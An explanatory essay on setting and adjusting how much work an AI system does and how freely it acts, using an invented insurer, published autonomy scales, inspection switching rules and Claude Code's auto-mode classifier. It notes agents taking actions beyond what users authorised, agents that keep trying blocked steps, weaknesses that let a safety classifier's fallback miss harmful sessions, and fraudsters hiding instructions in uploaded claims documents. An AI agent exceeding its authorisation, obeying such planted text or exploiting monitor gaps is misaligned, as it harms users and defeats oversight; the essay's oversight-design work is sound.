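# When to Change How Much an AI System Does and How Freely It Acts

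## What is being adjusted: the amount of AI work and its freedom to act

Banks, insurers, public offices and software firms now give part of their routine work to AI systems, which read documents, draft letters, write code and in some places decide simple cases. Many of these systems are agents, which are programs built around an AI model that can act through other software, such as by updating a record or releasing a payment. An organisation that uses an AI system has to decide how much of the work it does and how far it may act without a person's approval. Both decisions can go out of date within months as vendors replace models, error rates change and experienced staff leave.

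The amount of AI work in a workflow is its AI intensity, which covers the share of cases the AI handles, the number of agents or model calls, and the computation used on each case. The AI's freedom to act is its autonomy level, or how far it may act before a person must approve. This ranges from only making suggestions to acting with later checks or none. An organisation can change either one alone, though people often describe both as "more AI" or "less AI". The payments company Stripe, for example, has agents do a lot of work with little freedom. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), they produce more than 1,300 merged code changes a week, all of them after human review.

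### An invented insurer

The worked example throughout is an invented insurer that decides 1,000 claims a day with the help of an AI system. All its figures are made up.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims a day | 1,000 |
| Share of claims on which the AI errs | 2% |
| Cost of a wrong decision | $400 |
| Cost of one review | $6 |
| Share of errors that a careful review catches | 70% |
| Reviewers | 6 |
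| Claims one reviewer can check carefully in a day | 50 |

If the AI decides every claim without review, 20 wrong decisions a day cost the insurer $8,000. The insurer's review capacity, the number of AI outputs that qualified people can check carefully in a given time, is 300 claims a day. If reviewers pick those 300 at random, the sample will contain about 6 errors and they will catch 4.2 of them on average, which saves $1,680 and costs $1,800. Random checking therefore loses $120 a day, not counting the benefit of learning the AI's error rate. A small change in any of several of these figures would reverse that result, as would directing reviewers to claims where errors are more likely or more expensive.

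This insurer's AI might draft all 1,000 decision letters and send none. Or it might settle 50 small windscreen claims a day, 5% of the total, without approval, while staff handle the other 950 by hand. The drafting arrangement has high intensity and low autonomy, and the windscreen arrangement has the reverse. Adding a second model call to recheck every draft raises intensity, because each claim takes more computation, but gives the AI no more freedom. Letting the AI send the letters it already drafts raises its autonomy without increasing the number of claims it handles.

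### Five roles for the user

Several groups have published scales of autonomy for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and bases its scale on the role left to the user.

At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and makes the decisions. The agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion. For example, a claims handler would read the file, ask the agent for a summary of the repair estimate, and write the decision. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes work that needs expertise.

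At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and both can see the progress of the work. The handler might judge liability while the agent checks invoices, and the handler can edit or take over the agent's part at any time.

At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent now plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expert knowledge and preferences. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output or take control directly.

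At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent involves them only when it cannot continue, needs something such as a password, or is about to take a consequential action. The user may list in advance which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues give the example of a report, where the agent asks a level 3 user, or consultant, an open question about what it should look like, but at level 4 picks a format itself and asks the approver to accept or reject it. They recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions.

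At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. When a person approves every consequential action, the system is at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Hsu and colleagues put much the same arrangement at T2 on a scale from T0 to T4, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts it at A3 on a scale from A1 to A5. A policy that permits "level 3" is therefore unclear unless it names the scale, and it is safer to use the names of the roles instead of numbers.

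These scales descend from the ten levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

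### What the AI can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, distinguish what an AI agent is able to do from how freely it is allowed to act. They rate its capability from C1 to C5 and its permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. The capability rating caps the autonomy level, and reviewers then choose a level at or below the cap based on the possible harm, whether people can undo it, and who is accountable for it. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task, the company should redesign the application before using it.

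Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, and they rate it C4, capable of pursuing a goal through many steps unsupervised. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because an uncontrolled repair job can corrupt other systems that depend on the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but the company lets it only advise (A2) because there is no independent record to check its findings against, and nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. These cases show that a company can set a system's freedom to act separately from its capability, but not that doing so prevented any losses, since the paper reports no comparison with the same systems given more freedom.

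The separation matters because many reasons to change a setting involve no change in the model's abilities. For example, a reviewer might resign, or the insurer might start to accept injury claims. Zheng and colleagues note that the company can move the data-repair system from A3 down to A2, or back up, without reassessing its capability.

It is less clear whether low capability should always mean low autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only use a calculator and runs all day in the background with nobody watching. In Zheng and colleagues' table, a simple tool that returns results when called can reach A1 at most. Yet the calculator agent seems harmless because its reach is narrow.

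In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) treat reach as a separate dimension, which they call agency. It ranges from reasoning over text that a person supplies to making final entries in official records. They argue that an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run almost unattended because it cannot alter any record, while one that issues formal notices should wait for a person to start each step. Their chart of workable combinations of autonomy and agency is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Hsu and colleagues reach a similar view from banking. They argue that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Reach therefore helps set the autonomy ceiling, the highest level of autonomy that a given consideration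 permits.

Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder than assigning one. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then repeating the run with more and more user involvement until it passes a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. But an agent can fail the run without help because it is weak or because its developers built it to wait for approval, so the method partly mixes capability with autonomy, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate.

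### Effective autonomy

Records of real use are better evidence, and they often show that an AI has more freedom than the policy grants. Hsu and colleagues would classify a system by its effective autonomy, which is the freedom it has in practice, including what it gains when people approve actions without checking them. They would classify a system in which a person must approve every material action as T2 only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they classify the system as T3 regardless of how the software is configured. T3 is the tier where the agent handles the whole task and requests help when uncertain. Their paper is a working draft, and it gives no figure for how fast or how uniform approvals must be before the tier changes.

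Suppose the invented insurer requires a reviewer to approve all 1,000 decisions, but its six reviewers can carefully check only 300 in a day. If all 1,000 go out that day, at least 700 are approved without a careful check, and the AI is close to acting alone on those claims. Raising intensity without adding staff has therefore raised the AI's effective autonomy, even though nobody changed the autonomy setting.

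People also deliberately give the AI more freedom to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Users approve 97% of the prompts they still see. That rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless, but when Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The timing of a request also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible action.

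People oversee an AI agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions, so an organisation that counts only approvals can underestimate its oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### What a trigger consists of

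A trigger is a stated condition that requires the organisation to change or reconsider the intensity or autonomy setting when it is met. Writers on agents also use the word for conditions that cause escalation, in which the AI passes a single case or action to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as "escalation triggers". Escalation stops one claim but leaves the setting unchanged for the next, so a condition that only causes escalation is not a trigger in the sense used here.

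A complete trigger has a signal that someone measures, a threshold, a change to make when the signal crosses it, a person responsible, and a condition for reversal. Claude Code has a partial example. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approvals. This specifies the signal, threshold and change, but Anthropic's announcement gives no condition for going back to auto mode. The change may also be in the wrong direction, because in Anthropic's own test the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, a higher share than the human testers did. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were in a study environment with none of their own code at stake, so the comparison may understate how carefully developers check actions on their own projects.

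Under a full trigger, the insurer might again require a person to approve payments above $2,000 if a weekly audit finds that the AI erred on more than 3% of claims. The head of claims would make this change and reverse it after four consecutive weeks with error rates below 2.5%. How many claims the audit must cover for the 3% threshold to be meaningful is a statistical question. A trigger can also be based on time. Hsu and colleagues want each agent's record to name an accountable owner, a period of validity and a list of changes that void it. They also mention a stricter version in which the record expires after a set number of days unless someone validates it again.

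Seven kinds of change call for triggers:

- Risk: when errors become more frequent, more costly or harder to undo, the organisation lowers the autonomy level for the cases they affect.
- Data sensitivity: when the AI begins to handle more sensitive material, such as medical records in injury claims, the autonomy ceiling for that work comes down.
- Reviewer capacity: when the AI produces more than people can check carefully, the organisation cuts intensity, adds reviewers or openly accepts that some output will go unchecked.
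- Budget: when a further unit of AI work costs more than it returns, intensity falls, and autonomy should stay where it is.
- Model or vendor: when a new model replaces the old one, it starts at a lower autonomy level until it has passed tests on the organisation's own work.
- Incidents: when the AI causes serious harm or comes close to it, the organisation stops or narrows its work at once, before anyone has established the cause.
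- Human skill: when staff can no longer check the AI's work or do it themselves, some cases go back to people, which lowers intensity even if the AI is performing well.

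## How a trigger turns a measurement into a change

Suppose the insurer measures the error rate for its 3% trigger by having an auditor re-decide 100 of the AI's claims each week. If the AI got more than 3 wrong, the insurer first confirms that the result is not due to chance, then changes the setting and records the change. Later, it tests whether to restore the old setting.

Confirmation matters because small samples vary a lot. If the AI's true error rate stays at 2%, an audit of 100 claims will still find 4 or more errors in about 14% of weeks, so the trigger will fire about every seven weeks even though nothing has changed. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the trigger has a 57% chance of firing in a given week. Auditing 500 claims a week cuts the false alarms to about 5% of weeks and raises the chance of detecting the doubling to 85%, at five times the cost.

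These figures assume that the auditor finds every error. An ordinary careful review at the insurer catches 70% of errors, so it would measure a true rate of 2% as 1.4%, and the measured rate would not reach 3% until the true rate was about 4.3%. The insurer therefore needs either a more thorough audit or a lower threshold.

The record should include the date, the audit result, the model version, the old and new settings, and the person responsible. After a year, the insurer can use these records to count the false alarms and adjust the threshold.

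### Choosing a signal

Aviation researchers studied the choice of signal for adaptive automation, which moves tasks between a person and a machine as they work. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described several families of trigger.

Critical-event triggers change the setting when a listed event occurs, such as a warning of attack that switches on an aircraft's automatic defences. For the insurer, the event might be a storm that brings in thousands of unusual claims. These triggers need few resources and act quickly, but they miss any problem that nobody listed, and they can fire even when the operator is coping well.

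Performance triggers measure how well the person is working, for example by reaction time or missed signals. The insurer could track the share of known errors that its reviewers catch. The drawback is that these triggers can respond only after performance has fallen.

Physiological triggers use measures such as heart rate or brain activity to estimate workload before performance falls. The signals are noisy and the equipment is intrusive, so these triggers are hard to justify in an office.

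Model-based triggers predict the operator's workload from the tasks ahead. The insurer can do this with little more than arithmetic. If 1,000 decisions will arrive tomorrow and reviewers can carefully check only 300, the insurer can act today. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the estimate of review capacity.

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (2012), sorted triggers by whether the signal comes from the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, or time and place. This classification suits AI workflows better because it has a category for the state of the system itself, which includes the AI's error rate and model version.

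Adaptive automation in aviation typically gave the machine more to do when the pilot was overloaded. This practice transfers badly to a claims office, where the AI's output may be what overloads the reviewers. Giving the AI more work would then make the problem worse.

### Weighing false alarms against missed alarms

A stricter threshold catches more real changes but produces more false alarms. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows this trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of unauthorised actions that got through to 17%. That last figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from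 about 9% to 30%.

The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* lists common choices for factory inspection as a 5% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one, with either figure lowered if that mistake is expensive.

Suppose that when the trigger fires, the insurer enters a fallback state in which its six reviewers check 300 randomly chosen decisions a day before they go out. At an error rate of 2%, this loses $120 a day, as calculated in the first section, or $600 over a five-day week. At 4%, the 300 decisions contain about 12 errors, and reviewers catch 8.4 of them. Catching those errors saves $3,360 and the reviews cost $1,800, so the fallback gains $1,560 a day, or $7,800 a week.

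A missed alarm therefore costs 13 times as much per week as a false alarm. On these figures, the insurer should accept quite a few false alarms, provided each one ends quickly.

### Switching rules from factory inspection

Acceptance sampling has a complete set of rules for tightening and relaxing checks. An inspector examines a random sample from each batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch according to the number of defects. NIST, the US standards institute, traces the present rules to a 1963 military standard, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted with minor changes in 1974. That version is now ISO 2859-1.

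The scheme starts from an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate the buyer will tolerate over a long series of batches. Inspection begins at the normal level. Tightened inspection applies a stricter pass mark, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The table gives the switching rules from the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E.

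| Current state | Next state | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | 2 batches fail out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 batches in a row pass |
| Normal | Reduced | 10 batches in a row pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and the people responsible want the change |
| Reduced | Normal | 1 batch fails, or production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |
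| Tightened | Stopped | 5 batches in total fail during tightened inspection |
| Stopped | Tightened | The producer has taken corrective action |

The chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows the same counts for that standard, except that switching to reduced inspection requires a switching score of at least 30. Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a software manual, explains the scoring. If the sampling plan allows two or more defects, a batch earns 3 points when it would have passed under a limit one step tighter. If the plan allows one defect or none, a batch earns 2 points for passing. Any other result resets the score to zero. Reduced inspection therefore requires at least 10 qualifying batches in a row under the first kind of plan and at least 15 under the second.

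The insurer can treat each day's 1,000 claims as a batch. Suppose the first five days' results are pass, fail, pass, pass, fail. Two of the last four batches have failed, so tightened inspection begins on day 6. Days 6 and 7 pass, day 8 fails, and days 9 to 13 all pass, so normal inspection resumes on day 14. If five days had failed before any run of five passes, the insurer would have stopped relying on samples until it had fixed the cause.

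Inspection levels don't specify autonomy, so the insurer has to decide what the AI may do in each state. Under normal inspection, the AI could pay small claims and an auditor could sample them afterwards. In the tightened state, a person might approve the larger payments, and in the stopped state, staff would approve everything. This is within the spirit of the standard, since ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) covers records and administrative procedures. Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* adds that in the newest edition, "supplier" can include an internal supplier that passes work from one process to the next.

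The rules rarely raise a false alarm, but they can be slow to detect a real rise in errors. Suppose the auditor samples 80 claims a day and passes the batch if there are 5 errors or fewer. At a true error rate of 2%, a batch fails about once in 180 days. If the rate doubles to 4%, a batch still fails only about one time in ten, and the chance of moving to tightened inspection within the first five days is about 8%. If the rate jumps to 6%, that chance is 57%. The scheme therefore detects a sudden, large rise better than a gradual one.

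It also rests on assumptions that an AI system can easily violate. The tables in the 1999 ISO standard assume that defects occur randomly and independently, and batches should contain items of one type made under uniform conditions. An AI with a faulty instruction about storm damage may make the same mistake on every storm claim and no mistakes on other claims. Sampling each type of claim separately solves part of this problem.

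For critical defects, the same standard lets the responsible authority require inspection of every item and reject a batch if even one such defect is found. The insurer could apply the same rule to errors such as sending one customer's medical records to another, where waiting for a second failure would be indefensible.

### Adding up small excesses

A gradual rise in errors is easier to detect by adding up results over several weeks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced a method for this in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), which became known as the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of errors beyond an allowance and never lets the total fall below zero:

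S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + errors this week − k)

Here k is the weekly allowance, and the alarm sounds when S reaches the limit h. The insurer expects 2 errors in its weekly audit of 100 claims and wants to detect a rise to 4, so it sets k halfway, at 3. It sets h at 4.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

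In week 2, the sum stays at zero, so a good week does not offset later errors. Weeks 3 and 4 each add 1, week 5 adds nothing, and week 6 adds 2, which sets off the alarm even though no single week looks alarming.

The table below compares this rule with two rules that use one week of data at a time. The figures are averages for an audit of 100 claims a week.

| Rule | Weeks between false alarms (true rate 2%) | Weeks to detect a rise to 4% |
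|---|---|---|
| 4 or more errors in a week | 7 | 1.8 |
| 6 or more errors in a week | 65 | 4.7 |
| Running sum reaches 4 | 91 | 4.2 |

The running sum is slightly faster than the 6-error rule and has slightly fewer false alarms. The 4-error rule is much faster than both but has many more false alarms, so the choice between it and the running sum depends on how serious a false alarm would be. An insurer can also combine a running sum, to catch gradual drift in the AI's error rate, with a single-week limit, to catch sudden failures.

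### How much evidence a rise in autonomy needs

A few errors can show that something is wrong, but showing that serious errors are rare takes many clean cases. If serious errors occur at rate p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n (the "rule of three").

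If the insurer finds no serious errors in 300 cases, it can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. If it finds one serious error, it needs about 475 cases to support the 1% bound.

The insurer's AI settles 50 windscreen claims a day, so it takes six working days to settle 300 and twelve weeks to settle 3,000. Reviewing 3,000 claims at $6 each costs $18,000. If 300 reviews find no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 1%, but it rises to about 1.4% if reviewers catch only 70% of those errors.

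The cases must also resemble the ones the AI will handle after the change. Three thousand windscreen claims handled without error are little evidence that the AI can handle injury claims. The count also restarts when the model changes, although testing the old and new models on the same cases can shorten the wait.

A high approval rate cannot replace this evidence, because acceptance by an attentive user and acceptance by an inattentive one count the same.

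The insurer can learn little from its approval rate. If reviewers checked every claim carefully and caught 70% of errors, they would approve 98.6% of decisions at an error rate of 2%, and 97.2% if the error rate doubled. Reviewers who checked nothing would approve 100%, so a rule that raised autonomy after a month of 99% approval would reward inattention. Independent audits avoid this problem because the auditor decides the claim before seeing the AI's answer.

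### Two designs in use

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. After a single block, the agent is told to find a safer way and not to work around the block, and it continues. Anthropic intends the limits as a backstop for when an agent keeps trying to do something the user would not want. If the software reaches a limit while running without a user interface, it ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

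Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one forbidden step. The limit of 20 catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones, but a long session can also reach it through false blocks alone. At the measured false-block rate of 0.4%, a well-behaved agent would accumulate 20 false blocks after about 5,000 actions. A limit on blocks per hundred actions would avoid this problem, though it would need a minimum number of actions before it could work.

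The larger weakness is that dangerous actions the classifier lets through never count towards either limit, so the fallback is least likely to fire when the classifier is failing. Anthropic's figures measure how well the classifier judges individual actions, not how often the fallback stops a harmful session or interrupts a harmless one.

A second design changes autonomy separately for each type of work. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system of AI agents that repairs faults in a large cloud provider's network. It has five trust levels:

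- At level 0 the agent only advises.
- At level 1 it acts after a person approves.
- At level 2 it acts alone and a person reviews the result.
- At level 3 it handles approved categories of fault without human involvement.
- At level 4 it can also revise its own procedures.

To move up a level, the system must meet thresholds on several measures for a minimum period. These include its success rate and the rates of unnecessary repairs, automatic reversals and human overrides. If failures in one category of fault exceed a threshold within a set time, the system lowers the agent's trust level for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. Repeated human overrides lead to a review and possibly a lower level.

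Malik, who works at Microsoft, reports that the system is in production, resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human intervention, and makes unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases. These are his own results, and he doesn't give the number of incidents or the threshold values. He also doesn't report testing the demotion mechanism, for example by deliberately raising the failure rate in one category to see how quickly the level falls. The design is a useful pattern, but there is no evidence yet about how well its triggers work.

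Separate triggers can help the insurer catch a rise in errors that is limited to one type of claim. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 daily claims involve injuries, and the error rate on those rises from 2% to 10%. The overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.4%, which would not set off a 3% threshold, but a trigger for injury claims alone could catch the change. However, small categories produce little data. If only 5 of the 100 claims audited each week involve injuries, the auditor would expect to find one error every two weeks even at the higher rate, so the insurer would have to audit a larger share of injury claims than of other claims.

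Malik's use of overrides as a measure for promotion has the same problem as approval rates. A low override rate can mean that the agent is reliable or that engineers have stopped checking its work.

### How users change autonomy without a rule

Many people give an AI more freedom without any formal trigger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

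Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

That reading is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may come from users finding a setting they had always wanted. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early. Interruptions are also a rough measure of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical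 context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The study also found some evidence that results improved as the AI got more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models, a better product and more skilled users could all have contributed, so the figures don't prove that fewer interventions did no harm.

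Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when it released new models, and concludes from this that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The steady growth is also a warning for organisations setting triggers, because users' trust can keep rising without any new measurement of errors. Most of the study's data also come from software work, which is easier to check and undo than a claim payment. The insurer should track how often staff use automatic approval and treat a steep rise as a reason to audit.

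### Restoring autonomy

If the same threshold both removes and restores autonomy, the setting can flip back and forth. Suppose the insurer requires human approval after any week with more than 3 errors in 100 and stops requiring it after any week with 3 or fewer. If the true error rate is 3%, the setting will change in about 46% of weeks, and staff will have trouble knowing which rules apply.

The remedy is hysteresis, which means making the condition for restoring autonomy stricter than the condition for removing it. The insurer's trigger requires four consecutive weeks with error rates below 2.5%, which means at most 2 errors in each audit of 100. An AI that still errs on 4% of claims has about a 0.3% chance of passing any given four weeks. But an AI that is back to 2% has only a 21% chance, and takes about 12 weeks on average to qualify.

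This delay makes false alarms much more expensive. If each unnecessary week in the fallback costs $600, a 12-week false alarm costs about $7,000, nearly as much as missing a real doubling for a week. The sensitive 4-error rule, which gives a false alarm every seven weeks, is therefore a poor match for slow restoration.

A pooled test would be quicker. If the insurer restores autonomy after finding fewer than 10 errors in all 400 claims audited over four weeks, an AI with a 2% error rate has a 72% chance of passing on the first attempt. An AI with a 4% error rate has about a 4% chance. That risk is higher than before, but it may be worth taking for claims whose errors are cheap to correct.

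The inspection standards also make it harder to gain freedom than to lose it. Two failed batches lead to tightened inspection, and leaving it takes five passes in a row. Under MIL-STD-105E, normal inspection must then resume. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, also requires the producer to have corrected the cause, and even then says only that normal inspection "may" resume. The stricter rule in MIL-STD-1916 makes sense for AI systems, because an error rate can fall for temporary reasons, such as a quiet month with few difficult claims.

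The introduction to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) describes the move to stricter inspection as "automatic protection", while the responsible authority decides whether to allow lighter inspection. The new edition also adds an even lighter level, in which inspectors skip some batches entirely, and both the producer and the product must qualify for it.

There are good reasons to treat autonomy the same way, lowering it automatically and raising it only by deliberate decision. If lowering autonomy has to wait for a committee to meet, errors continue in the meantime, whereas a delay in restoring it usually takes only some extra staff time. Raising autonomy also requires judgements that go beyond counting errors, such as whether the clean cases resemble future ones and whether anyone found the cause of the earlier errors. Malik's system, by contrast, both promotes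 and demotes agents automatically, which may be tolerable where software can reverse every repair.

Automatically lowering an AI system's autonomy is safe only if the fallback works. If the insurer's trigger sent all 1,000 claims to reviewers who can check 300 carefully, they would build up a backlog or approve claims unread. Human approval may also catch less than an automated check. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, caught fewer planted commands than its classifier did. The insurer should test the fallback before relying on it. For some work, narrowing the task or stopping the system entirely will be safer than manual approval.

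When raising autonomy requires a deliberate decision, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent, because a manager who restores autonomy takes the blame if something goes wrong and gets little credit if it goes well. To prevent this, the insurer can set a date by which the head of claims must either restore the old setting or record a reason for keeping the restriction.

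## Changes in risk: higher stakes, harder-to-reverse actions and rising error rates

An AI system can become riskier even if its model stays the same, because its mistakes can start to matter more or happen more often. The table lists six ways this could happen at the invented insurer.

| Change | Example | What to measure | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger stakes | Average claim values rise | Average cost of a wrong decision | Review more claims before payment |
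| Less reversible actions | Instant payments replace three-day transfers | Share of wrong payments recovered | Hold payments for a day, or require approval |
| Wider scope or new tools | The AI can now cancel policies | Tools and claim types in use | Let the AI only advise on the new work |
| More exposed people | More claimants need the money for rent or treatment | Share of claimants in hardship | Have a person decide refusals |
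| Hostile environment | Fraudsters learn which claims get no review | Claims just below the approval limit | Check some of those claims at random |
| Drift | Repair prices rise but the AI uses old ones | Error rate in independent audits | Require approval for the affected claim type |

Some of these changes, such as a new tool or payment method, need a manager's approval, so the insurer can require a new risk assessment before they take effect. Others, such as drift and fraud, happen without anyone approving them, and the insurer will find them only by measuring.

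Giving an agent a new tool can raise its autonomy even if nobody changes its official level. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks, defines an agent's autonomy by the tools it can use to read information or change things, and the checks it cannot bypass. By that definition, a claims agent that gains the power to cancel policies has more autonomy, even if people approve the same share of its actions. The survey also found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change live systems. A good record at summarising claims is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely cancel policies.

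Past error rates can be misleading in a hostile environment because fraudsters choose which claims to send. If they learn that the AI pays windscreen claims under $500 without review, they will send more of them, and errors will rise in a category that used to look safe. They can also hide instructions to the AI in the documents they upload, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

### When a review is worth its cost

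A review pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

chance of error × share of errors a reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of a review

At the insurer, a review costs $6, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and an error costs $400. Reviewing a claim is therefore worthwhile when its chance of error is above $6 / (0.7 × $400), or about 2.1%.

The average claim has a 2% chance of error, just below this cut-off. That is why checking claims at random lost money in the first section, since each $6 review saved only $5.60 on average. But some claims are much more error-prone than others. Suppose past audits, grouped by the type and size of claim, give these estimates:

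| Group | Claims a day | Chance of error | Expected errors a day | Saving per review if an error costs $400 | Saving per review if an error costs $1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 10 | $28.00 | $84.00 |
| B | 150 | 4% | 6 | $11.20 | $33.60 |
| C | 200 | 1% | 2 | $2.80 | $8.40 |
| D | 550 | 0.36% | 2 | about $1 | about $3 |

The rule selects groups A and B, which together make up 250 claims a day. They contain about 16 errors, and reviewers catch 11.2 of them. This saves $4,480 and costs $1,500, for a net gain of $2,980 a day. Random checking used 50 more reviews and lost $120.

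If the cost of an error rises to $1,200, the cut-off falls to about 0.7%. Group C then qualifies too, so 450 claims a day need review, which is more than the insurer's six reviewers can check carefully.

The cost of an error can triple even if claim values stay the same. For example, an insurer might pay out $1,200 on each wrong decision but recover an average of $800 by stopping the bank transfer in time, for a net loss of $400. If it switches to instant payments and can no longer recover anything, it loses the full $1,200. Holding payments for a day might restore most of the recoveries while still letting the AI decide claims without approval.

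The insurer can work out in advance when to change the setting. Group C becomes worth reviewing when an error costs more than $857, and group D when it costs more than about $2,400. If the cost falls below $214, group B is no longer worth reviewing. Each month, the insurer can compare its average cost per error with these figures and change the setting if the cost has crossed one of them.

The rule responds less well to a general rise in errors. If the chance of error doubles in every group, group C reaches 2%, still just under the cut-off, so the rule selects the same 250 claims. But the errors that get through, because reviewers miss them or because nobody reviews the claim, rise from 8.8 to 17.6 a day, and their daily cost rises from $3,520 to $7,040.

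The insurer therefore also needs a limit on the losses that remain after review. In group A, the AI would now be wrong on 20% of claims, and 6% would still be wrong after review. If staff working without the AI would make fewer mistakes at an acceptable cost, they should take over those claims. This would lower the AI's intensity as well as its autonomy.

### What the calculation leaves out

The $400 in the formula is the insurer's cost. If the AI wrongly refuses a $2,000 claim, the customer loses $2,000 and the insurer may even save money, unless the customer complains. A rule based only on the insurer's costs would therefore direct reviewers toward overpayments and away from wrongful refusals. Adding the customer's financial loss to the formula would partly correct this, but months without medical treatment are much harder to price, as is a pattern of refusals that discriminates against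 one group of customers.

The formula also treats errors as independent. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, an outdated price list causes the AI to misjudge 500 low-risk claims. This adds an average of 5 errors and $2,000 in losses a day, but the insurer would lose $200,000 in a single day.

A few random reviews are much more useful here than the formula implies. If a reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting the error on each claim, checking 5 of the 500 gives a 99.8% chance of finding the problem, at a cost of $30. That assumes reviewers don't all miss the error for the same reason, such as relying on the same outdated price list. The insurer should check a few claims of every type early in the day, including types below the cut-off, so that it can stop the rest before they go out.

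Checking low-risk claims also helps keep the error estimates current. Reviewers who never look at group D won't notice if its error rate rises from 0.36% to 3%. The insurer would then lose another $5,800 a day while the old estimate kept those claims out of review. An independent audit that tracks a running sum of errors, as described in the previous section, could catch this drift.

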